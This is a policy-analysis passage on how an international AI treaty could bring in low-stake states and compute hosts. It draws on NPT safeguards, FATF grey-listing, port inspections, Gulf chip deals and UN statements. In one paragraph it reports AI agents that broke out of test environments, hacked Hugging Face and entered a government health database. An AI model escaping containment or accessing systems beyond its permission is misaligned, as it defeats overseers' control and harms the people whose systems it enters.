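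Argentina and Brazil had long called the treaty discriminatory, and both had enrichment programmes outside international inspection. But neither had a pressing military reason to build a bomb. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." In 1991, the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other, and full IAEA safeguards followed in 1994. When Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, they were already doing most of what it required, and trust between them had lowered C, the cost of complying.

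### Inspections for countries with almost nothing to inspect

Full safeguards would be a heavy burden for a country such as Samoa. From 1974, the IAEA therefore offered a small quantities protocol, an addition to the safeguards agreement. A state qualified if it held less than 1 kg of plutonium or its equivalent in enriched uranium, 10 tonnes of natural uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium, and had no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. The protocol suspended most reporting and all inspections while the state stayed below these limits. More than 100 states have concluded one, according to an IAEA guide.

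The small quantities protocol is the closest precedent for an AI treaty that low-stake states could sign with little burden, but it had a serious flaw. The duties it suspended included a state's first report on its nuclear material and the special inspections that might have checked that report. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that the IAEA could not verify that a state qualified, and accepted the state's word unless it had information that cast doubt on it. A qualifying state could hold up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which is about what the agency considers enough for one bomb after processing.

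In June 2005, the IAEA's governing board accepted that the small quantities protocol was a weakness. The same month, it approved a protocol on the old terms for Saudi Arabia, which later began building a research reactor. That September, the board changed the standard text. According to the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), a state that has a nuclear facility, or has decided to build one, no longer qualifies for the protocol. States that do qualify must submit an initial report and allow inspections, but they can combine their regular reports into one a year.

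The board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one, so each had to agree to the change. At the time, 76 states had protocols in force (IAEA 2005). Fifteen years later, 31 states still had the old text, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote to ask them to change it (IAEA 2020). The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 13 states with the old text in June 2025 and 86 with the new one, together just over half of the 191 states with safeguards agreements. The agency says it can no longer reach any conclusion about whether the 13 are using their nuclear material peacefully. Saudi Arabia had given up its protocol by June 2025.

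An AI treaty could copy the revised protocol almost word for word. A country with no cluster above the treaty's limit would count its chips once, file a short report each year, accept occasional inspections and give notice before approving a large data centre. This would probably cost less than the $1m a year assumed for a treaty office.

A bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1974, so the nuclear limits have not had to change. An AI treaty's compute limit, however, would have to tighten as training methods improved. If every small state had to consent to each change, some would probably still be bound by the first limit when a few dozen chips could train a dangerous model. The original text would need to include the power to tighten the limit without each state's consent, which would make small states more nervous about signing it.

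AI inspectors could also concentrate on the countries that could train a forbidden model soonest. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to make material for a weapon by each possible route. It classes the routes as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more), and checks the shorter ones more often and more intensively. An AI inspectorate could similarly estimate how long a country's chips would take to train a forbidden model.

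### Conditions of sale and Resolution 1540

Article III also restricts trade. Members may sell nuclear material and specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA monitors what they sell. At first, the buyer could keep the rest of its programme closed to inspectors. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada. The reactor used heavy water from the United States, and India had promised both countries that it would use their supplies peacefully.

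The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A 1978 American law required most buyers to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards, and the whole group adopted the same condition in 1992. A country that wanted a foreign reactor gained little by staying out of the NPT, since it had to accept the treaty's inspections anyway. In the signing condition, this raised X, the loss a country avoids by joining.

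In 2008, at Washington's urging, nuclear suppliers exempted India from the condition that buyers forgo nuclear weapons, because India was a large enough customer to resist it. India had agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspection but kept its weapons, and it obtained much of the trade that other countries had earned by forgoing them.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, binds all states, whether or not they have signed a non-proliferation treaty. It requires them to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups, to secure related materials and to control their export. The council acted soon after investigators exposed a network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, which had sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution applies to NPT members and also to India, Israel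 and Pakistan, which have never joined the NPT. Pakistan, which then had a seat on the council, voted for it.

The council could pass a similar resolution on frontier AI. The precedent fits reasonably well because most frontier developers are private companies. The resolution would need the consent of the United States and China, which both have a veto. If both agreed, it would bind the other 191 UN members whether they wanted it or not.

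Passing a resolution does not give states the ability to carry it out. Some small states have struggled to write the laws that Resolution 1540 requires, and the Security Council's committee relies mostly on national reports and offers of help. A state that hosted compute and opposed an AI resolution could pass a law and file its report without enforcing the law at the data centre.

### Did the treaty restrain anyone?

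Downs and colleagues' objection to treating compliance as evidence that a treaty works applies strongly here. Suppose ten countries want a bomb and stay out of the treaty, while all the others join. If those ten then build bombs, every non-party has one and no member does, even though the treaty changed no one's mind. India, Israel and Pakistan all stayed out and all have nuclear weapons, which fits this pattern well.

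In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the NPT's effect from the preferences of the states that joined. They estimated how willing each state was to bind itself from its record on other treaties, then compared members and non-members with similar preferences. States that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The method assumes that a state's record on other treaties reflects its attitude to the NPT, but a government that readily signs trade and human-rights treaties may be less willing to give up nuclear weapons.

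Quantitative studies disagree about the NPT's effect on proliferation. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 13 of them and discusses whether statistics can answer the question at all. Nuclear programmes are rare, and researchers have few non-members to compare because nearly every country has joined. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, a superpower's threats can push a state both to join and to stop its weapons work, which makes the treaty's own effect harder to isolate.

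CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives two explanations from Fuhrmann and Lupu of how the treaty might work: inspections reduce uncertainty about what other states are doing, which gives states more to lose by cheating, and domestic politics help hold a government to its promise. The article adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

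North Korea comes close to being an exception. It joined in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992, though the treaty allows about eighteen months. American intelligence agencies suspected that it had by then separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs. After inspectors found discrepancies in its accounts, it gave the required 90 days' notice in March 1993 that it would leave, but suspended the notice with one day left. In 1994, the United States promised it two reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year in return for freezing its programme. That deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003, North Korea said it was leaving and that only one day of its old notice remained. It tested a bomb in 2006. The other members have never agreed on whether it legally left.

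For an AI treaty, the six-year delay may be a more useful warning than the withdrawal, because a host that had signed but not yet admitted inspectors could finish several training runs in that time. In mid-2025, three NPT members still had no safeguards agreement in force.

### Were the promises to the poorer members kept?

One old complaint among poorer NPT members is that Article IV has brought them little. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which helps countries use nuclear methods in medicine, farming and energy, has a core budget of a little under €100m a year for about 150 countries, or roughly €650,000 each. The programme also does little to reward joining the NPT, because a country qualifies by joining the IAEA. Pakistan receives help although it has never signed the NPT.

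Nuclear aid may also help weapons programmes. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow compared records of IAEA projects with countries' weapons programmes. They found that countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to be working on weapons. This may be partly because a leader who already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for that kind of help. Hymans (2011) doubts that civil nuclear aid usually advances weapons work. Drawing on the case of Tito's Yugoslavia, he argues that it may hamper a developing country's weapons capacity by giving its scientists more independence.

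American officials defend the bargain. In the speech *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, Ford (2018), then an assistant secretary of state, presented nuclear technical aid as a benefit that developing countries receive because of the non-proliferation regime. The argument has some force, since few governments would sell a reactor to a country that refused inspectors.

The second complaint is that the nuclear powers have not disarmed. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. Scheinman (2021), a former American envoy on the NPT, describes a split between those who see slow disarmament as bad faith and those who blame it on relations between the major powers. Before the 2026 review conference, a group of governments warned in a United Nations working paper that limited progress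 on disarmament was undermining confidence in the treaty.

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. Their latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these meetings should not focus on regional disputes. The divisions extend beyond Iran, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds them in disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

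Disappointed poorer members have stayed in the treaty and complained. More than 70 states have also joined a separate treaty, in force since 2021, that bans nuclear weapons, but none has left the NPT over Article VI. Membership is a small burden for them, and they still benefit from their neighbours' promises. The same would probably be true of small states in an AI treaty, but that would not reassure a compute host that had given up $300m a year in exchange for promises.

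The attacks on Iran raise a harder problem for hosts. The superintelligence draft allows members to bomb hardware as a last resort, so a host might fear that its chip register would serve as a list of targets. The IAEA had been inspecting the Iranian sites before the attacks, though its board had also found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. In January 2026, the agency told Iran that without access and reports it could not rule out that nuclear material had gone missing. Iran replied that the attacks had made normal inspections "legally untenable", according to the IAEA (2026).

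### Uranium, chips and copied weights

Fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain an explosion, is hard to make and leaves traces. In 2025, IAEA inspectors made nearly 3,000 verification visits, collected nearly 1,000 samples and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). A swab from a wall can reveal what a plant has enriched. When South Africa joined the treaty, inspectors compared its uranium stock with years of production records and found no sign that any was missing.

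A country that promised to delete a model could not offer the same proof, because it could have kept a copy of the weights. Inspectors would have to prevent dangerous models from being trained, because they could not reliably recover every copy afterwards.

Chips resemble uranium more closely because inspectors can count them, but inspectors cannot tell from a chip what it has computed. Useful products are also harder to separate from dangerous ones in AI than in nuclear technology. A model that finds flaws in software can help both a hospital and the people attacking it, whereas a medical isotope cannot become a bomb.

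Nothing in AI obviously corresponds to the nuclear protection that West Germany and Japan received. The threat of nuclear retaliation deters a government that has something to lose, but it would not deter an AI system that had escaped control, and it would do little about a criminal group that nobody could identify. The nearest substitute might be a promise to help repair hospitals and power grids after an AI-assisted attack, or to share defensive tools beforehand. Peru's government might value that more than a military guarantee, but its hospitals would still need people to install the tools.

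## Can denying chips and markets replace payment?

The ozone treaty's trade ban and the nuclear suppliers' conditions of sale both increased what a country lost by staying out. If that loss were large enough, an AI treaty could bring in a compute host without paying it anything, and the rich members would need a much smaller fund.

### When exclusion is enough

The compute host in the earlier example would sign if side payments and avoiding exclusion were together worth $260m a year. Suppose it also makes $400m a year renting chips to customers with nothing to hide, and the treaty's members refuse to sell new chips to non-parties. If the host refused to sign, its loss would depend on how much of this business it could keep by buying chips from someone else.

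| Share of the business a rival supplier could save | X, the loss from exclusion | Payment still needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400m | None |
| 25 percent | $300m | None |
| 35 percent | $260m | None (break-even) |
| 50 percent | $200m | $60m |
| 75 percent | $100m | $160m |

In practice, the host would lose this business gradually, over several years, because it would keep the chips it already had. But the embargo would also shrink H, the income from evaders, since a haven needs chips to rent to them.

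Denying chips and markets works only if the countries or companies imposing the embargo control something scarce and none of them breaks it. Each seller loses revenue by taking part. If three companies could each sell the host $1bn of chips, each would prefer to sell while the other two refused. Nuclear suppliers eased their restrictions on trade with India in 2008 because they wanted access to its market. The host must also believe that signing would end its exclusion, or the threat gives it no reason to sign.

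A chip embargo would have little effect on a small state with no data centres, so the regime's members would have to withhold something it uses, such as cloud services or the newest models. Washington has already shown that it can restrict access to models. In June 2026, Newswav's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* reported that Anthropic, at the US government's direction, had moved to restrict foreign nationals' access to some of its most advanced models.

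### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no treaty and relies on exclusion. Its 39 members write standards that nine regional bodies extend to more than 200 economies, according to *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022). Three times a year, FATF publishes a grey list of countries that have promised to fix weaknesses in their controls and a black list of countries that have not cooperated. Iran and North Korea are almost always on the black list.

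Many banks cut off grey-listed countries even though the FATF does not tell them to. Customers there need more checks, and a mistake could get a bank in trouble with regulators. Local banks then find foreign transactions slower and more expensive, and press their own government to change the law. Zerden describes how this happened in Thailand and the Philippines.

Julia Morse (2019) tested this mechanism in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*. She found that listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) led international banks to move resources away from listed countries and significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. In her data on 39 countries from 2010 to 2015, bank inflows to the ten that the FATF had grey-listed fell by around 15 to 16 percent.

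*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), is larger in scope. It covers 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. Because many things besides a listing can drive investors away, such as a poor credit rating or high American interest rates, it uses a statistical method that selects the relevant ones from a long list. Grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. For a country with an annual output of $40bn, that is $760m in a quarter. The small state's $1m treaty office would not be worth that risk.

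Other studies find smaller effects. Kida and Paetzold themselves list several earlier ones that found little or no effect, including one on 38 tax havens. In *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) re-ran the models behind the claim that investors flee listed countries, and they later showed that the results depend on the choice of countries and the definition of a listing. In the newest estimate, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) separated the effect of the announcement from what banks had already done while the FATF was still deciding. They put the fall at 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $130m to $260m for the same country, which is still far more than most small governments would spend on compliance.

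Lagarda and Verastegui found that flows recovered by only 40 to 70 percent after countries left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed. An AI regime that worked through private companies might have the same problem, since a treaty cannot require cloud providers to return to a state it readmits.

The FATF's record also doesn't show whether the exclusion achieves its purpose. Zerden points out that Morse did not test whether listing reduced money laundering. A government can pass a law to please bankers without enforcing it. Kida and Paetzold saw signs that some of the missing money had moved into informal channels, though not enough to account for most of the fall.

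A published list of compute hosts that refuse inspectors could put pressure on them even without an export ban, because banks might charge more to finance their data centres, or decline to. But the list would need a credible author. In 2019, the European Commission proposed its own money-laundering list of 23 places, including Saudi Arabia and four American territories, and the EU's member governments rejected it.

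### Inspecting ships in port

Shipping had havens long before computing did. A shipowner can register a vessel in a country with low fees and light rules, traditionally one such as Panama or Liberia, and sail it anywhere. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control and began to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it, and ships that are repeatedly detained can lose access to the region's ports.

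The main shipping conventions on safety and pollution also require members to give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than their own, a rule that an AI treaty could copy. Shipowners therefore cannot avoid the standards by registering in a country that refuses to sign, because inspectors in Rotterdam apply the same standards to every ship. Members do not have to ban trade with that country to enforce the rule.

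Inspections seem to improve ships. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff (2008) estimated from Swedish inspections that a ship had 63 percent fewer faults at its next inspection. Sabine Knapp, Govert Bijwaard and Christiaan Heij (2011) used half a million ship arrivals to estimate that the average inspection saved between $70,000 and $190,000 by reducing the chance of losing a vessel, though the typical saving was much smaller. In *Flagging Standards* (2006), Elizabeth DeSombre argues that this kind of pressure led the open registries to raise their standards, but only to a middle level, below that of the strictest maritime countries.

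Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil to buyers not bound by Western sanctions. Many change flags often, and some fly the flags of countries that have not registered them. They can largely avoid inspectors because they load in Russia and unload where governments want the oil. Port inspections therefore work best on shipowners who need European trade.

Ships also differ from models in that they must enter a port, where an inspector can board a tanker and see the corrosion. A regulator in Brussels cannot tell from testing a chatbot which country's chips trained it.

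### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to combine these models. An International AI Organisation would judge each country's regulation and leave governments to deal with their own companies. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the proposal would regulate models above 10^24 FLOP, the same level at which the superintelligence draft bans training.

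Certified countries could refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries specialised chips. Both rules could be conditions of certification, so each newly certified country would have to apply them too. American aviation regulators already do something similar. They rate a foreign country's safety authority, and if it falls short, none of that country's airlines can open new routes to the United States.

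The import rule would be hard to apply. A customs officer can recognise a refrigerator, but a car or an insurance policy may depend on software whose origin the seller does not know. The chip rule would be easier to apply because a few companies make the chips and exporters already need licences for them.

Trade law would probably allow certification if it were designed carefully. In the 1990s, the United States barred shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1998, its appeal judges accepted the aim but objected that Washington had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with these four. After the United States offered talks and accepted other, equally effective ways of protecting turtles, the judges upheld the revised scheme in 2001. An AI club that wrote its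 standard in private and then applied it to everyone could lose a similar case.

The superintelligence draft combines its chip embargo with rewards and other kinds of pressure. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to sign once they understand the danger. They would offer hesitant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and turn to sanctions and visa bans if that failed. The draft therefore keeps a form of payment, but a smaller one, because members would be sharing what they already own.

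### Chips for the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have accepted conditions on hosting data centres to get chips. G42, an Emirati AI company, began removing Chinese hardware in 2023 to protect its access to American technology. When the United States backed the large Abu Dhabi site in May 2025, the Emirates promised to align their national security rules with America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology. They also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home.

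In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Each allocation would be enough for about 2.7 of the 90-day, 10^26 FLOP runs in the earlier calculation.

No donor had to pay for any of this, and the Emirates offered to invest their own money. Both countries are rich, so a grant would have meant little to them, but they could not buy elsewhere what an American licence gave them. This is the strongest evidence that exclusion can replace payment for a state that hosts compute.

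The terms, as Washington has described them, are meant to keep chips and secrets from China. They do not limit the size of a training run or require a safety institute to test the models. The Gulf precedent shows that Washington could ask for such limits and tests, but not that the same hosts would accept them as readily. A host that has to keep Chinese engineers out loses some customers, but a cap on training could remove its reason for building the site.

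American companies also want the sales, and so do the officials who see exports as a way to keep the Gulf from relying on Chinese technology. If a host breached a safety condition, Washington would have to hold back chips that it wanted to sell. The remote-access rule shows that Washington will sometimes do this when the concern is China.

### The Paris Call

President Macron's idea is to use markets. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting at the French presidential palace on 9 November 2026. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, a public store of evaluation results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers commit to disclosing known risks, being able to shut down models under their control, and supporting independent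 testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The version on the Dutch site lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The list has kept changing because the Call is open to new signatories, as Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reported. Anadolu counted six states and ten companies on 10 November. Two weeks later, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

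*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November. The Call sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

In a video message to a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Macron argued that market access should depend on agreeing to the Call's principles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The proposal has no legal form yet. The EU could most easily provide one, since its AI Act already keeps some systems off a market of about 450 million people.

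The text would first have to be more precise. It calls for developers to comply with standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so a company could satisfy a weak authority in one country and a strict one in another. A regulator could refuse a model that failed a named test, but would struggle to refuse one for insufficient transparency.

A condition on market access would mainly pressure developers, who want to sell in Europe. Paraguay sells no frontier AI, so the threat of losing customers would not influence it. A country that hosts compute would feel pressure only if the rule also covered where a model was trained or run, because developers might then avoid that country. If large deployment markets such as Nigeria and Indonesia applied the same condition, a developer outside the regime would lose those customers too. These countries would then be helping to enforce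 the regime, and might want something in return.

### Who gets round it, and who pays

Exclusion tends to work on average but fail against the most determined states. Grey-listing has led many countries to change their laws, but Iran and North Korea have stayed on the black list for years. That record would be tolerable for money laundering, where every reduction helps, but a single host willing to accept exclusion could undo a ban on dangerous training. Defenders of pressure can reply that a frontier run needs thousands of recent chips, which are harder to smuggle than money. That argument works as long as both conditions hold.

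China is the obvious alternative supplier. Its chips are weaker and already scarce, so it could probably save only a small part of an excluded host's business today. But each exclusion would send Chinese chipmakers a customer. If Chinese chips could save 20 percent of the example host's $400m business now and 40 percent a few years later, that host would go from signing without payment to needing $20m a year. China could also offer models that anyone can download, which would weaken a threat to withhold American ones.

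Some hosts have leverage of their own. Malaysia does roughly an eighth of the world's chip packaging and testing, so a supplier that cut it off would threaten part of its own supply chain.

Poorer countries would bear more of the cost. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows from grey-listing was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, where foreign banks matter more. *Do Things Fall Apart?* (2024) argues that the listing process has implicit biases and affects developing countries disproportionately. Zerden, citing Morse's research, reports that at least eighteen official American allies have appeared on the grey list, which partly answers the charge of bias. But even an unbiased list would hurt a poor country more than a rich one with the same failings.

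An AI regime could make this worse by withholding services. Suppose Malawi's government misses two reports on its chips because the only official who knew how to file them has left. Cutting off its cloud services might shut down a hospital's records system, while a grant to train a second official would cost a few thousand dollars. Members could avoid most of this harm by giving small states time to fix mistakes, exempting health and emergency services, and saving chip embargoes for hosts that can comply but choose not to.

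The countries under pressure would usually have had little part in writing the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the November summit that small states "often do not have the opportunity to share perspective" on rules that affect them. António Guterres noted there that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Advocates of pressure answer that a dangerous model may arrive before 190 governments can agree on a text. They may be right about the timing, but governments that resent a rule are less likely to search a data centre to enforce it.

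### Do the United States and China need anyone else?

The case for a small club is that frontier developers and advanced chip-making are concentrated in about six countries, whose governments can meet in one room and change a threshold in a week. They would not have to pay states whose signatures add little safety, and would avoid the weak terms that Barrett and Harstad expect from very large treaties.

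Fear of catastrophe could keep the United States and China in such a club, as in the earlier model of two racing powers, without the agreement of states like Paraguay. The club could then enforce its rules on other states by controlling the chip supply, much as the nuclear suppliers did with reactor sales.

Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They chose a two-member council because fewer parties can change the rules faster, but they argue that a halt must bind every country. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, and a joint pause without global enforcement would eventually fail when another contender caught up.

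One argument for universal membership is that chip sellers cannot do some things without the host government, such as search a building in Johor. A small club's members might also disagree about which countries to punish, since each would be tempted to excuse its own friends, as Washington did with India. If the two powers fell out, a treaty centred only on them would probably collapse, while one with 150 members might at least keep its inspectors and its register of chips.

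A club that reserves frontier chips for its members would also invite suspicion, because it would protect their companies from competition as well as their citizens from disaster. Outsiders could not easily tell which motive was stronger. Many governments made the same complaint about the nuclear powers, but those governments at least got inspections of their neighbours in return.

Ship inspection suggests a compromise. A group of fewer than thirty governments detains ships in European ports, but the rules they enforce come from the International Maritime Organization, which has more than 170 members. These include open registries such as Panama and Liberia, which therefore help write the standards that inspectors in Rotterdam apply to their ships. An AI treaty could similarly let every member vote on general standards while a small group controls chips and responds to emergencies. The United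 States and China would have to accept that other states could write rules for their companies, and getting them to agree may be harder than getting Malaysia to sign.

The small club's power over hosts also fades with time, because falling compute needs let a host do more with the chips it already owns. A host that would sign today to keep its chip supply might later have little reason to. The two powers could manage without Malaysia for a few years, but its signature would also be easiest to get during those years.

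## What do governments outside the frontier ask for?

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Governments had new reasons to worry. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. During the week of speeches, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia has no frontier developer, so limits on training in Australia would not have prevented the breach.

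*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments outside the Western AI powers and China. Requests from eight of them fall under four headings: a voice in the rules, access to the technology, protection from harm, and freedom from restriction.

| Government | What its speaker asked for | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados | Rules that every state can help to write | Voice |
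| South Africa | An African part in the rules, and more processing of minerals in Africa | Voice, access |
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI | Voice, protection |
| DR Congo | A fund for capacity-building, and no "intelligence divide" | Access |
| Pakistan | A slower frontier, as long as a few states or companies do not control access | Protection, access |
| India | A right for each nation to develop its own models | Access, freedom |
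| Nigeria | Attention to AI's benefits as well as its dangers | Freedom |
| Argentina | No rules in advance, and limited liability for companies using AI agents | Freedom |

### A voice in the rules

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Assembly that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Few states have had that opportunity. In 2024, an advisory body that Guterres had appointed looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declaration from Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The G7 members had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none.

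The UN created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance partly to include governments outside the frontier. It began in September 2025, held months of consultations on several continents and met for two days in Geneva in July 2026. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries there were new to AI talks. The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. One of its recurring themes was protecting children from harm by AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

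The two chairs' summary is not binding. The next co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings at a second session in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The Center expects this to be difficult because universal membership gives the forum its legitimacy but also makes agreement harder.

A treaty could give low-stake states a vote as well as a seat at no cost to donors, but it would take time. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, said a common legal framework was long overdue and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention. The UN's cybercrime convention was adopted in December 2024, five years after the General Assembly decided to start work on it. A compute threshold could become outdated in that time. If compute needs keep falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years, below the ceiling in the superintelligence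 draft. Negotiators could let a technical body adjust the threshold, but most members would then lose their say over the treaty's most important number.

A convention would also need American support. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A convention that every state had helped write would come close to what he ruled out.

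### Access, and the minerals behind it

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the same meeting that his country took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The worry has some basis, since in June Washington had Anthropic restrict foreigners' access to some of its best models.

The milder treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend could meet Pakistan's condition if it required any model that passed its audit to be on sale to every member on the same terms. The superintelligence draft would be less likely to meet it because, although it would bind American and Chinese companies too, it would preserve the present order, in which all the leading developers are in two countries.

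India wants to develop AI models as well as buy them, and its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to do so in line with its own priorities. Whether a treaty would allow this depends on its threshold for training compute. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that surprised American investors in early 2025, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. India could repeat that run in three or four months with 1,000 H100s. The superintelligence draft would ban such a run, while a treaty that audited only runs above 10^25 FLOP would not examine it.

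DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt, and backed a UN capacity-building fund. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also cited Africa's minerals in arguing for its role in the rules. Both were reminding richer countries that the industry needs these minerals, though neither threatened to withhold them.

Mineral exports probably give Congo and South Africa little leverage in a negotiation over chips. Congo mines more than 70 percent of the world's cobalt, and when it suspended exports in 2025, the price more than doubled within the year. But most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and phones, and a chip factory needs very little. South Africa mines most of the world's platinum and ruthenium, which manufacturers use to coat the hard disks that data centres buy in large numbers. A ban on exporting either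 metal would raise the cost of storage, but it would also cut off income that South African mines need. Minerals might help both countries win factories or investment, but are unlikely to win them a seat on a council that sets compute limits.

Other poor countries made similar requests. Bangladesh had no minerals to offer, but its prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). She also objected to standards that these countries had not adequately helped to write, so she linked access to AI with a say in its rules.

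### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to the Chinese-language news report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). Global Issues reported beforehand that the organisers had left out military AI and planned no negotiated outcome. They expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend.

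Mottley argued that safety and inclusion cannot be separated, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. This makes capacity-building a safety measure, which gives donors worried about frontier risk a reason to support it. The argument is strongest for training testers and investigators. It is weaker for providing chips, because a regulator doesn't need its own chips to order a bank to stop using a chatbot.

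The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks and an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of compute through shared regional pools of chips.

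If fifteen Caribbean governments rented a pool of 1,000 B300 chips at late November's price, they would pay $63m a year, or $4.2m each. That is more than the $3m a year that the earlier example assumed for a large deployment market's whole safety office, which is presumably why the summit turned to companies and foundations. At 40 percent use, the pool could reach 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days, so under the superintelligence draft it would have to be listed on the chip register and be monitored. The island that housed it would then have to carry out duties that had previously required nothing of it.

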